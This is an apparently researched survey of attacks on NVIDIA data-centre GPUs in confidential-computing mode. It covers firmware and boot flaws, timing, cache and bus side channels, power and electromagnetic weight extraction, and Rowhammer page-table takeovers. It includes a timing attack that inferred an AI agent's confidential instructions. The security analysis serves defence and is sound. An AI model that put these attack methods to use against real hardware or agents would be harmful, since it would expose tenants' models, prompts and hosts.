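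Revocation doesn't help if the flaw is in a boot ROM. hexkyz and SciresM write that in 2018 a boot ROM flaw in another of the Switch's processors "obliterated" the console's chain of trust. NVIDIA can't fix a boot ROM flaw on chips it has already sold, so a serious one in the H100's FSP could affect every H100 until its owner replaced the GPU.

### Faults at boot

An attacker can also make correct firmware fail by glitching the chip's voltage, as hackers did with the Xbox One. On NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip for cars and embedded devices, a well-timed voltage drop can reactivate a factory bootloader that NVIDIA disables before sale. The attacker can then run code with the highest privileges and extract the chip's boot code and the keys for later boot stages.

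The Tegra X2 doesn't support CC mode, and the successful attack on it doesn't show that the same attack works on an H100. NVIDIA doesn't describe its fault-injection defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how much better protected the newer chips are. Two checks on the FSP's firmware should help, although someone holding the board might bypass or replace the separate security chip, leaving only the FSP's own check. From what NVIDIA has published, the later stages seem to get only one check each.

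### Stolen signing keys

An attacker with NVIDIA's production signing keys could write firmware that passes the boot chain's checks. Attestation might still catch it, because its hash would not match NVIDIA's reference values, but that depends on which program the attacker replaced. Firmware that collects the measurements or signs the report could misreport what started after it.

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA's network. The group claimed to have about 1 TB, including schematics, firmware and information about Falcon. NVIDIA confirmed that the attackers had taken employee credentials and proprietary information. Windows malware signed with two of NVIDIA's certificates soon appeared. Both certificates had expired, but Windows could still accept drivers signed with them.

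Those certificates identify Windows software, and a GPU's boot ROM doesn't rely on them. There is no public evidence that the thieves got the keys for signing GPU firmware. The CMP 170HX unlock suggests they didn't, at least for Ampere, because with the production keys Krohn and his collaborators would not have needed to guess a test key and exploit a bug.

The theft may still have affected Hopper. NVIDIA announced the H100 the following month, so its design files could have been on the network. Those files might help someone find a flaw, but having them would not be enough to break CC mode.

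### Insiders and governments

An insider who controlled both NVIDIA's firmware signing and its reference values could release firmware that copied tenants' data out of the GPU, then list that firmware's hash as correct so that attestation would succeed. The insider might need help from several colleagues, but NVIDIA doesn't publicly document how it divides these powers among its staff.

An insider might also look for copies of the GPUs' private identity keys, which would let them impersonate real GPUs. NVIDIA writes that it retains the public half of each key pair. This implies that it doesn't keep the private half, but customers have to trust NVIDIA on this.

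A government could order NVIDIA to do what a dishonest insider might do secretly. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to do this. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a Hopper GPU, and NVIDIA denied there were any. The regulator published no technical evidence, and because the firmware is closed, NVIDIA could not easily prove its denial.

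Customers could make secret, targeted firmware harder to deploy by accepting only versions that many others also run. A public log of every release would make this easier, because a version built for one victim would either be missing from the log or be visible to everyone. Neither measure would reveal a hidden function in the firmware that all customers use. To look for one, independent reviewers would need the source code and a way to confirm that it compiles to firmware with the same hash as the firmware on the GPU.

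## What do shared caches, timing and bus traffic reveal about a neural network?

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. The GPU runs each layer as one or more kernels, small programs that it launches in sequence. Someone who can't read the numbers may still see how long each kernel runs, how much memory it reads and writes, and which addresses it accesses. Security researchers call these unintended signals side channels.

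The signal depends on the type and size of the layer. Take two layers that each output 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, so with 4,096 inputs it has about 16.8 million weights. A ReLU layer has no weights and only replaces negative numbers with zero. If every number crosses the memory bus exactly once, the traffic looks like this:

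| Layer | Bytes read | Bytes written | Bytes read per byte written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 33,562,624 | 8,192 | 4,097 |
| ReLU | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |

The ratio is enough to tell them apart. An observer can also work out *m*, the number of inputs to the fully connected layer. The layer wrote 8,192 bytes at two bytes per value, so it has 4,096 outputs. It read 2*m* bytes of input and 8,192*m* bytes of weights, a total of 33,562,624 bytes. Dividing that total by 8,194 gives *m* = 4,096.

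These counts reveal the model's architecture, meaning the types, sizes and connections of its layers. They don't depend on the values of the weights, so to get a working copy, the attacker would still have to train new weights or steal the originals some other way.

Real traces are harder to interpret. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* that a typical network launches between 65 and 1,500 kernels, and that one convolution, the main type of layer in image recognition, can take more than ten. Caches absorb some of the traffic, and several types of layer write as much as they read. When the researchers classified each kernel by its own measurements alone, they got about 30% wrong. They did better with a method from speech recognition that uses the neighbouring layers as context.

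A language model's running time also reveals roughly how long its answer is, because the model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs through all its layers for each.

### A program on the same GPU

In the first attacks, a spy program on the victim's GPU read performance counters to measure how much it competed with the victim's program for the hardware, according to Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) in *Spy in the GPU-box*. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) used this method to recognise websites, time keystrokes and recover details of a neural network's architecture. *Leaky DNN* (2020) extracted secrets of a model from the way a GPU switches between programs. Both attacks are now outdated, partly because NVIDIA has released a driver patch that can stop ordinary users from reading the counters, according to Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) in *NVBleed*.

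A spy can work without counters if it can measure time. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) attacked an AI agent, a language model that takes actions for its user. The agent's confidential instructions told it either to ask before consequential actions or to take them without asking. The spy ran on the same A100 and repeatedly timed a short kernel of its own, which showed when the GPU was busy with the agent.

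The agent used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token activates only a few of many sub-networks called experts. The model had processed the instructions before the spy started measuring, but they still influenced which experts ran. The agent's software ran each expert separately, so the choice of experts affected the timing. In the main test, the spy identified the setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

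The attack relied on favorable conditions. The spy knew the model, the task and the two possible settings, and had already timed both on that GPU. Nobody else was using the GPU. The probing also raised the agent's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. The signal would probably be weaker on the many systems that batch the experts into a fixed sequence of kernels. The spy learned one fact about the prompt and nothing about the values of the weights.

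### A program on a linked GPU

Dutta and colleagues put the spy and the victim on different GPUs in the same server, a DGX-1 with eight P100s. Over NVLink, a program can place data in another GPU's memory, and that GPU's second-level cache then holds a copy. The spy filled part of the victim's cache this way, waited, and timed its reads of the same data. A slow read meant the victim had probably pushed the spy's data out of the cache.

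With only ordinary user access, the spy identified which of six programs was running with 99.91% accuracy. It could also distinguish four versions of a small neural network, because the average number of cache misses rose from 5,653 with 64 hidden neurons to 10,197 with 512. The neural network test was preliminary and ran on a quiet machine, and a busy server would add noise.

NVLink leaks too, because two programs that use it at once slow each other down. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) presented early results, and Zhang and colleagues extended the idea on P100s and on V100s rented from Google Cloud. They tried to recognise 18 programs, ten of them neural networks. Their best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches, was 97.78% with counters and 96.77% with timing alone. When the victim spread its work over eight V100s, the timing score fell to 73.41%. The spy chose from a list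 of known networks, and the researchers left the recovery of individual layer sizes to future work.

They also found a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud whose GPUs shared an NVLink connection, even though neither machine was using it to communicate. Timing didn't work there, so the spy installed an older driver in its own virtual machine, which let it read the NVLink counters. It then identified, with an F1 score above 88%, which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering.

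### Tenants who share a server but not a GPU partition

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits one NVIDIA GPU into instances with their own compute units, memory and cache, but the separation is incomplete. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that instances share the last-level address-translation cache, where the GPU keeps recent conversions from a program's addresses to physical ones. It also cites two newer attacks. *Behind Bars* (2026) found leakage between cache partitions, and *MIGraine* detected another instance's page faults, which occur when a program needs memory that isn't in place yet.

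Their own attack targets the GH200, which joins a Grace CPU to a Hopper GPU. When a program on the GPU keeps using data in CPU memory, the system moves that data into the GPU's memory. One driver handles these moves for every tenant. The spy triggered moves of its own data and timed them, and long delays showed that the driver was busy with the victim. (*Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* had used similar delays in 2022 to predict a network's sequence of layers.)

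The spy, running in another MIG instance, identified which of 20 language models the victim was using with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 72% when the researchers trained their classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. For the small model Gemma 3 1B, the spy estimated the number of tokens processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens, provided the model handled one prompt at a time.

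NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, but the name of the model and the length of a prompt can still be useful to a competitor.

Even GPUs with no link between them usually share the server's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, ran a spy program on one GPU that timed reads from its own buffer in that memory. The reads slowed when a language model on another GPU was sending data through the same memory controller. The tests covered five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three machines, including servers with Blackwell GPUs.

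The duration of the slowdown had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the length of the model's answer. The attacker could also use it to tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy, as long as refusals were shorter than normal answers. But the victim had to keep some of its data in CPU memory and send data there steadily. The attack failed on about a third of new victim processes. A production setup with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, sent its data in bursts that leaked too little information to use.

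### A probe on the bus

Hu and colleagues considered an attacker who owns a device with a GPU and wants the network inside it. Their system, later named DeepSniffer, uses the addresses and timing of memory traffic, plus the size and timing of transfers over PCIe. It doesn't use the data itself, so encrypting the data doesn't stop it. They tested it on a K40, an old data-centre GPU, but got the traffic figures from NVIDIA's profiling tool. The test therefore shows what such a trace would reveal, but not that a probe can collect one.

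DeepSniffer recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. The architecture alone helps an attacker craft adversarial inputs, such as images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. Knowing the architecture raised the success rate of these attacks from 14.6–25.5% to 75.9%.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, recovered the weights as well. They connected a commercial PCIe analyser between a computer and three GeForce gaming cards, the newest an RTX 2080 Ti. They first ran known networks to learn which kernel belonged to which type of layer. Then they recorded the PCIe traffic while the victim's network processed a single image. About 1% to 2% of the captured packets were useful, and these contained the commands, kernels and weights in plaintext.

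Rebuilding a network took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies scored exactly the same as the originals on 10,000 test images. This worked because the attackers read the weights directly off the bus instead of inferring them from timing or traffic volume.

### Which of these attacks work in CC mode?

None of these studies targeted a GPU in CC mode, so the verdicts below are inferences from how each attack works. They apply when one tenant has the whole GPU and the attacker is outside the tenant's CVM.

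| Attack | What it recovered | In CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Rendered Insecure*, *Leaky DNN* | Architecture details | Blocked: no spy on the GPU, counters off |
| Fu and colleagues | One setting in the prompt | Blocked: no spy on the GPU |
| Dutta and colleagues | Program, size of one layer | Blocked: no access to the victim's GPU memory |
| Zhang and colleagues | Program or known network | Unclear: traffic volume may still show |
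| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Known model, token count | Blocked: no second tenant on the GPU |
| Song and colleagues | Answer length, refusals | Possibly still works |
| Hu and colleagues | Architecture | Mostly blocked if the memory is HBM |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Blocked: PCIe traffic is ciphertext |

Giving each tenant a whole GPU provides most of the protection. Disabling the counters helps less, because newer spy programs need only a clock. Zhang and colleagues found a leak between virtual machines in which the spy program read counters on its own GPU, so disabling the victim's counters might not have stopped it. Encrypted NVLink hides what the GPUs send but not necessarily how much. However, the study didn't test newer servers, which connect their GPUs through switches.

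The attack by Song and colleagues is the most worrying for a tenant in CC mode, because the GPUs still share the server's memory controller. The spy's slowdown depended less on the amount of data than on how many different memory pages the victim touched. At 4 GB/s, a victim that kept reusing a small region barely affected the spy, while one that used a large region was easy to detect. CC mode passes data through staging buffers, so it might accidentally weaken the signal if the driver keeps reusing a small set of them. Nobody seems to have measured this. A cloud provider could remove most of the signal by placing tenants on different memory controllers.

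A dishonest host can watch traffic in the staging buffers directly, which is easier than any of these attacks. If the model moves data to the CPU as it generates, that traffic could be enough to estimate the length of an answer.

For bus probes, the location of the memory matters more than whether it is encrypted. On an H100, the addresses that DeepSniffer needs travel inside the package, and only PCIe is within easy reach. The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts the data in its memory chips outside the package, but NVIDIA doesn't say that it hides the addresses. If it doesn't, an attacker with a probe could learn a model's architecture more easily from this GPU than from an H100 with plaintext HBM. (*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) credits the B100, a Blackwell GPU, with encrypted HBM, which NVIDIA's own documents don't confirm.)

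Encrypting HBM would make no difference to the cache and timing attacks, because the spies never read the victim's data from memory.

Gu and colleagues point out that attacks that require a shared GPU become critical once someone breaches the CVM. An attacker who takes over the whole CVM hardly needs them, since the weights and prompts pass through it in plaintext. They are more useful to someone who controls a single unprivileged program inside the CVM, such as a plug-in or another customer's job. The PCIe firewall doesn't separate programs that belong to the same tenant, so a spy program like the one in *PolicySniff* could use timing to spy on the others. A company that serves many customers from one CVM therefore has to isolate them from one another itself.

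It is still unclear how much an attacker could learn about a language model from these side channels. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that nobody has systematically studied those from attention or the KV cache inside TEEs. Both depend on the user's text, so they are more likely to leak information about prompts and answers than about the weights, which are much harder to reach.

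## What do power and electromagnetic emissions reveal about a neural network?

Electrical emissions can reveal a network's weights, at least on small chips, because the emissions depend on the numbers the chip is calculating with. None of the timing and cache attacks on GPUs described so far recovered weights.

A chip draws extra current whenever its transistors switch. Current produces a magnetic field, so a nearby sensor can detect the changes. If a register goes from 0000 to 1111, four bits flip, and the chip draws slightly more current than if the register had gone to 0001. Researchers call the number of flipped bits the Hamming distance, and they also use the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in a value.

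The effect is measurable on ordinary graphics cards. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) repeatedly ran the same instructions on an NVIDIA RTX 3060 with different data. The card used more power when more bits flipped, with a correlation of 0.964 (1 would be a perfect straight line).

### Guessing a weight and checking the guess

An attacker can exploit this small effect with correlation analysis. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace of the signal each time. The attacker then guesses a weight, predicts how strong the signal should be for each input if the guess is right, and compares the predictions with the traces.

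Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input, and the measured signal follows the number of 1s in the binary product. The measurements below are invented and assume the weight is 3.

| Known input | Measured signal | Prediction for weight 1 | Prediction for weight 3 | Prediction for weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
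| Correlation with the signal | | 0.39 | 0.97 | −0.22 |

For an input of 5 and a guess of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so the prediction is 4. The guess of 3 matches the measurements best.

A layer of a neural network adds up many such products. If the attacker had to predict the final sum, they would have to guess all its weights at once. But a GPU usually builds the sum in steps, adding each product to a running total in a register:

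new total = old total + weight × input

An attacker who knows the running total and the next input has to guess only one weight. The correct weight gives them the new total, which they use to guess the next weight. With 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, there are about 35,000 values to try each time.

### What the experiments recovered

Power and electromagnetic emissions most easily reveal what the GPU is being used for. Taneja and colleagues identified websites from the power and frequency readings of Apple's M1 GPU, which any program on the computer can access. Their classifier, trained on one model of computer and tested on another, picked the right website out of 100 on its first guess 27% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. They also cite earlier work that identified websites from the electromagnetic radiation of separate graphics cards.

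In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered network architectures with a $3 magnetic sensor. They placed it within a few millimetres of a desktop graphics card's power cable and took 47,000 samples per second. A GPU idles briefly between the steps of a network, which makes the signal drop. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the type of each step from the signal between drops.

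Maia and colleagues needed only one trace per network, although the GPU had to process a large batch of inputs at once to give a clear signal. On a Titan V, the classifier labelled 96.8% of the samples correctly. They recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. They also estimated the settings (hyperparameters) of convolution layers, such as filter size, with 96% to 97% accuracy. They couldn't recover weights because the signal depended on the type of operation and not noticeably on the values being processed.

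The attack works best if the attacker can train the classifier on the same model of GPU. For a GTX 960, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 61.3% when the training data came only from other cards. The sensor can be placed on the power cable of a PCIe H100, but the H100 version in most large servers gets its power through the circuit board, so an attacker would have to measure somewhere else.

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered more of the hyperparameters from Google's Edge TPU, an embedded accelerator that uses about 2 watts. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface, and placed a probe where the signal was strongest. For each layer, they tried all 5,528 possible combinations of type and settings on the device, kept the one whose trace best matched the victim's, and went on to the next layer. Guessing two layers at once would have meant trying about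 30 million combinations. They report 99.91% accuracy on real networks, including ResNet-50, but did not try to recover weights.

In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used emissions from the same type of chip to recover the network's inputs, which for a language model would be the user's prompt. The paper describes attacks that need physical access as infeasible in data centres. That holds only if the operator is honest, which CC mode doesn't assume.

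In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used correlation analysis to recover weights from the GPUs in NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as cameras and robots. They removed the heat sinks and placed a probe between capacitors in the circuitry near the chip. They knew the network's architecture and had an identical device on which they could set the weights and find out when each one affected the signal.

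Collecting the traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. The network was a version of EfficientNet, an image-recognition model, with random rather than trained weights. Horvath and colleagues recovered parameters from its first two layers on the Jetson Nano and its first layer on the Orin Nano. They write that they lacked the computing resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

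| Study | Device | Source of the signal | Traces | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taneja and colleagues | Apple M1 GPU | Built-in sensors | 15 seconds per visit | Website |
| Maia and colleagues | Desktop NVIDIA cards | Sensor beside the power cable | 1 | Architecture, some hyperparameters |
| Kurian and colleagues | Edge TPU (embedded) | Probe on the chip | Victim's trace, plus one set per layer for comparison | Hyperparameters |
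| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Nano (embedded) | Probe between capacitors | Up to 20 million | 9,564 weights and biases |
| Horvath and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano (embedded) | Probe between capacitors | Up to 3 million | 316 weights |

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) concludes from BarraCUDA that even commercial, closed-source GPU platforms are susceptible. This is true of the two Jetson devices, but none of the experiments in the table used a data-centre GPU.

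### From thousands of weights to billions

After aligning the traces, Horvath and colleagues needed about six minutes to recover each 16-bit weight. At that rate, recovering all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model would take about 91,000 years on one machine, or nine years on 10,000 machines. The work is easy to divide among machines because the attacker can use the same traces for every weight.

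The number of traces therefore doesn't have to grow with the size of the model, but it does grow with the noise. If the correct guess has a correlation of ρ with the signal, the number of traces needed is roughly proportional to 1/ρ². A GPU's arithmetic units are grouped into streaming multiprocessors, which run in parallel. If a probe picks up *k* of them equally and only one is handling the target weight, ρ falls by a factor of √*k*, so the attacker needs *k* times as many traces.

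The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor, and the H100 in large servers has 132. By this estimate, the attacker would need 2.6 billion traces instead of 20 million, which would take 3.6 years to collect at the Jetson Nano's pace. An H100 would run the network faster, though, and a probe close to one multiprocessor would pick up less from the others. Horvath and colleagues suggest using several probes on large GPUs but didn't test this.

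The estimate is also rough because other differences between chips matter. The Orin Nano has eight multiprocessors, but attacking it took fewer traces than attacking the Jetson Nano, perhaps partly because its weights had only 8 bits. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs tend to give off stronger signals than CPUs because they use more power. The stronger signals make it easier to see when a GPU is busy, but much of the extra power comes from other calculations that hide the one the attacker wants.

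Weights are harder to guess when the hardware combines several products in one step. The Orin Nano can multiply four pairs of 8-bit numbers and add the results in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations instead of 256. In a test on a single layer, Horvath and colleagues avoided this problem by setting three of the four inputs to zero. That is harder in later layers because their inputs come from the layers before them.

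Data-centre GPUs run language models mainly on tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in one operation. If each visible result depended on eight 16-bit weights, there would be 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many to try.

The attacker also has to know the inputs. CC mode hides a tenant's prompts, but if the tenant runs a public chatbot, the operator can send it prompts like any other user. But a language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using a table that is part of its weights. If the table is secret, the attacker still doesn't know what goes into the first multiplication. An image network is easier to attack because the image itself goes into the first multiplication.

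Stealing a whole language model from an H100 this way therefore looks impractical with the published methods, but a better probe or statistical method could change the noise and arithmetic behind that conclusion.

### What a partial result is worth

An attacker may not need the whole model to fool it. Maia and colleagues trained substitute models with the architectures they had recovered, then looked for images that fooled the substitutes. When the target was one of three ResNet networks, 84% to 99% of these images also fooled the target. The substitutes worked about as well as ones built with full knowledge of the architecture.

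If a few recovered weights showed that a tenant's model was based on a public one, the attacker would know the public model's token table. If the tenant hadn't changed that table, it might solve the problem of unknown inputs. The attacker could then concentrate on the weights the tenant had changed.

Encryption keys are a much smaller target than a model's weights. Researchers developed these methods in the 1990s to extract keys from smartcards. An attacker can often guess a 256-bit key one byte at a time, with 256 possibilities for each of its 32 bytes. A stolen session key could then be used to decrypt the weights in recorded PCIe traffic, as could a key read from HBM. None of the experiments described here targeted a GPU's encryption engines, so they don't show how well those engines would resist such an attack.

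### Why encrypting HBM would not stop these attacks

A GPU has to decrypt a weight before multiplying it, so encrypting the memory would not change the signals from the arithmetic units. Horvath and colleagues predicted the signal from the running total in a register, which would be plaintext even if the memory were encrypted. Encryption would change the signals from the wires between the HBM and the GPU die, which would carry ciphertext.

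Memory encryption would also add a new target. The encryption engines would process terabytes per second with the same key, so an attacker could collect many traces. AES engines that resist power and electromagnetic attacks are usually several times larger than ordinary ones. The earlier estimate that encryption engines would take up 0.2% of Rubin's transistors assumed ordinary engines.

### Defences and their costs

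Masking splits each secret into random parts. Instead of multiplying an input *x* by a weight *w*, the GPU picks a random number *r* and calculates:

*w* × *x* = (*w* − *r*) × *x* + *r* × *x*

Neither product on the right depends on *w* alone, so a prediction based on *w* no longer matches the signal from either one. The GPU must do at least twice as many multiplications and needs a steady supply of random numbers. It must also keep the parts separate until the end of the calculation, which is difficult for steps such as ReLU. Masking is exact for whole numbers but can introduce rounding errors with the floating-point numbers common in AI.

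Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight affects which part of a trace. If a weight can appear in any of *n* positions, a simple attack needs about *n*² times as many traces. A better attack adds up the signal from all the positions and needs only about *n* times as many. With the better attack, shuffling a filter's nine weights would raise the number of traces needed from 20 million to 180 million. GPUs are fast partly because they read memory in a regular order, so shuffling individual weights could slow them considerably. Shuffling larger blocks would slow the GPU less but might give the attacker fewer positions to search.

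Horvath and colleagues also propose a change with less overhead for networks with 16-bit weights. The GPU could start each running total with the layer's bias, a secret number that it normally adds at the end. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, from about 4 billion combinations. This adds almost no work, but it doesn't protect layers without biases, which are common in language models. Horvath and colleagues don't measure the overhead of any of these defences.

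Maia and colleagues tested the effect of noise by running unrelated work on the GPU alongside the network. Their classifier's accuracy fell below 50% when this work took up 45% to 50% of the GPU's capacity. A cloud customer would pay for that capacity and the power it uses. Noise only delays an attacker who uses correlation analysis, because the attacker can average it out with more traces.

Two other defences from the same paper also reduce efficiency. The owner can process inputs in small batches, which weakens the signal but leaves much of the GPU idle. The owner can also add dummy steps whose results the network doesn't use. The classifier still recognised these steps, but the attacker couldn't tell them apart from the real ones. Each dummy step adds to the response time.

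Metal shielding blocks electromagnetic fields without slowing the calculation. But the shield has to let hundreds of watts of heat escape from the GPU, and power still has to enter through wires that the attacker can measure. An operator could also remove any shield outside the package. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings of Horvath and colleagues and recommended that users prevent physical access, which a cloud customer can't do.

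### Power readings in CC mode

Data-centre GPUs measure their own power and temperature, so an operator may not need a probe to get a rough power signal. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't specify whether the "card health" data that stays available in CC mode includes power readings, or how often they update.

Built-in sensors reveal far less than a probe. Taneja and colleagues estimate that their attacks leaked about 0.1 bits per second. Even if weights could leak this way, extracting an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights at that rate would take about 40,000 years. The readings could still show when a model is working and roughly how long its answers are.

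NVIDIA could make the readings less frequent or less precise, which would not disadvantage the tenant but would make it harder for the operator to manage power and cooling. The operator could still measure the power going into the server. That signal would include the other GPUs, the fans and the CPUs, so it would reveal less about any one tenant unless that tenant was using the whole machine.

Hiding power readings also doesn't hide the effect of power use on speed. Taneja and colleagues found that an AMD RX 6600 at its power limit ran more slowly when its data caused more bits to flip, so they could learn about the data from timing alone. They suggest running chips well below their power limits to avoid this slowdown. For a data-centre GPU, that would sacrifice some of the performance the customer is paying for.

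## Can an attacker alter GPU memory without reading it?

An attacker who can't read a model may still be able to damage it, or change the few bits that control which program can access which memory. The H100 stores data in HBM without a MAC, so it can't cryptographically detect a changed weight. The remaining check is the error-correcting code (ECC), which is designed to correct accidental faults.

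ECC stores a few check bits with each block of data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, because any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the block is still closest to the original, so the GPU can restore it. After two flips, several valid blocks may be equally close, and the GPU can only report an error. After three flips, the nearest valid block may be the wrong one. The GPU then flips a fourth bit to match that block and continues as if it had corrected the error.

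ECC also has no secret key, so an attacker who could drive signals onto the HBM wires could write a new weight with matching check bits. An attacker who made the memory discard a write, as DDRop does on DDR5, would leave the old data in place with its old check bits, which still match. A MAC would stop the first attack, but stopping the second would also require a counter.

### How Rowhammer flips bits

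Rowhammer changes memory without a probe. DRAM cells sit in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each opening drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. Periodic refreshes normally restore that charge in time, but a program that opens the same row many thousands of times between refreshes can flip bits in its neighbours. The program never accesses those neighbouring rows, so access control doesn't stop the attack.

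Newer memory chips detect rows that are opened unusually often and refresh the neighbouring rows early. This defence, target row refresh, can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to exceed that limit.

### From damaged models to control of the host

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with ECC turned off. They found only eight bit flips across four memory banks, but a single flip reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition networks by between 56% and 80%. In one demonstration, accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. One flip can do this much damage because it can change a weight enormously. For example, flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight of 0.5 turns it into 32,768.

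In GPUHammer, the attacker and victim take turns running programs on the same GPU. The attacker first looks for weak cells in their own memory, then tries to get the victim's data placed there.

Three attacks presented in April 2026 targeted the GPU's page tables. If a bit flip changes a page table entry to point to the wrong physical address, a program may gain access to someone else's memory. A program with enough control over the tables can read and write all of the GPU's memory, and sometimes the host's.

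- GDDRHammer, from UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech, gave an ordinary program access to both GPU and CPU memory, according to Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.
- Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, attacked the page directory, which is one level above the page tables. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives their totals as 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on the A6000.
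- *GPUBreach* (2026) reached full control of the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which host memory a device can access. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, as saying that the last step exploited memory-safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

GDDRHammer and GeForge needed the IOMMU off. *GPUBreach* assumed that ECC was off. That is realistic for some rented machines, since the paper reports two cloud providers that disabled ECC by default on A6000 and A4000 cards.

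### GPUThor and error correction

Until August 2026, attacks produced too few flips to put two or three in the same small block. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out how the GPU merges repeated memory requests and how often the memory's built-in defence acts, which let them hammer the target rows up to 6.6 times as intensively as GPUHammer had.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB, ECC off |
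|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The GPUThor figures are scaled up from four banks per card, which hold between 0.25 and 0.5 GB. All four cards belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory, not HBM.

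With ECC off, those banks contained 387 cases of two flips within 16 bytes and two cases of three. Lin and colleagues infer that NVIDIA's ECC on these cards protects each 16 bytes of data with one byte of check bits. (Eight check bits are too few to detect every double flip in 128 bits of data, so the real scheme must either miss some or differ in its details.)

They could test ECC only on the A6000, because the other cards were in a cloud whose provider didn't let customers turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, about one per hour of hammering. Each error made the card unusable until a reset. They also found one triple flip that the GPU reported as corrected although the data was wrong.

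Both kinds of error let an unprivileged program take over the host. After the triple flip, the GPU kept running, and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. After a double flip, the GPU detected the error but let running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted page table. This version worked only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable cells without triggering error handling took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

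### What is known about HBM

HBM can suffer from Rowhammer too. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, tested six HBM2 stacks and found bit flips in every tested row. The weakest row flipped after its two neighbours had each been opened 14,531 times, which took 1.3 ms, well within the 32 ms refresh window. In the worst row, 247 of 8,192 bits flipped, which Olgun and colleagues consider enough for practical attacks.

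RowPress is a related effect in which an attacker keeps a row open for longer instead of opening it more often. In the same study, holding rows open for the maximum time the memory standard allows reduced the number of openings needed to flip a bit by a factor of about 220 on average.

These stacks were on FPGA boards, where the researchers controlled each memory command directly. For the main measurements, they turned off refresh and ECC, and turning off refresh also disabled the built-in Rowhammer defence. In a separate test, they worked out how that defence chose which rows to refresh, then bypassed it. A program on a GPU has far less control, because its requests go through caches and a memory controller that may merge or reorder them.

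Nobody has publicly shown Rowhammer flips in HBM on an NVIDIA GPU. GPUHammer found none on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30, which has HBM2. The GPUThor attack also failed on several cards with GDDR6 or GDDR6X, including NVIDIA's newer Ada generation. Lin and colleagues say that those memories may have a different defence that takes a more sophisticated attack to defeat, or may not be vulnerable. The failures on HBM are encouraging but don't show that it is safe.

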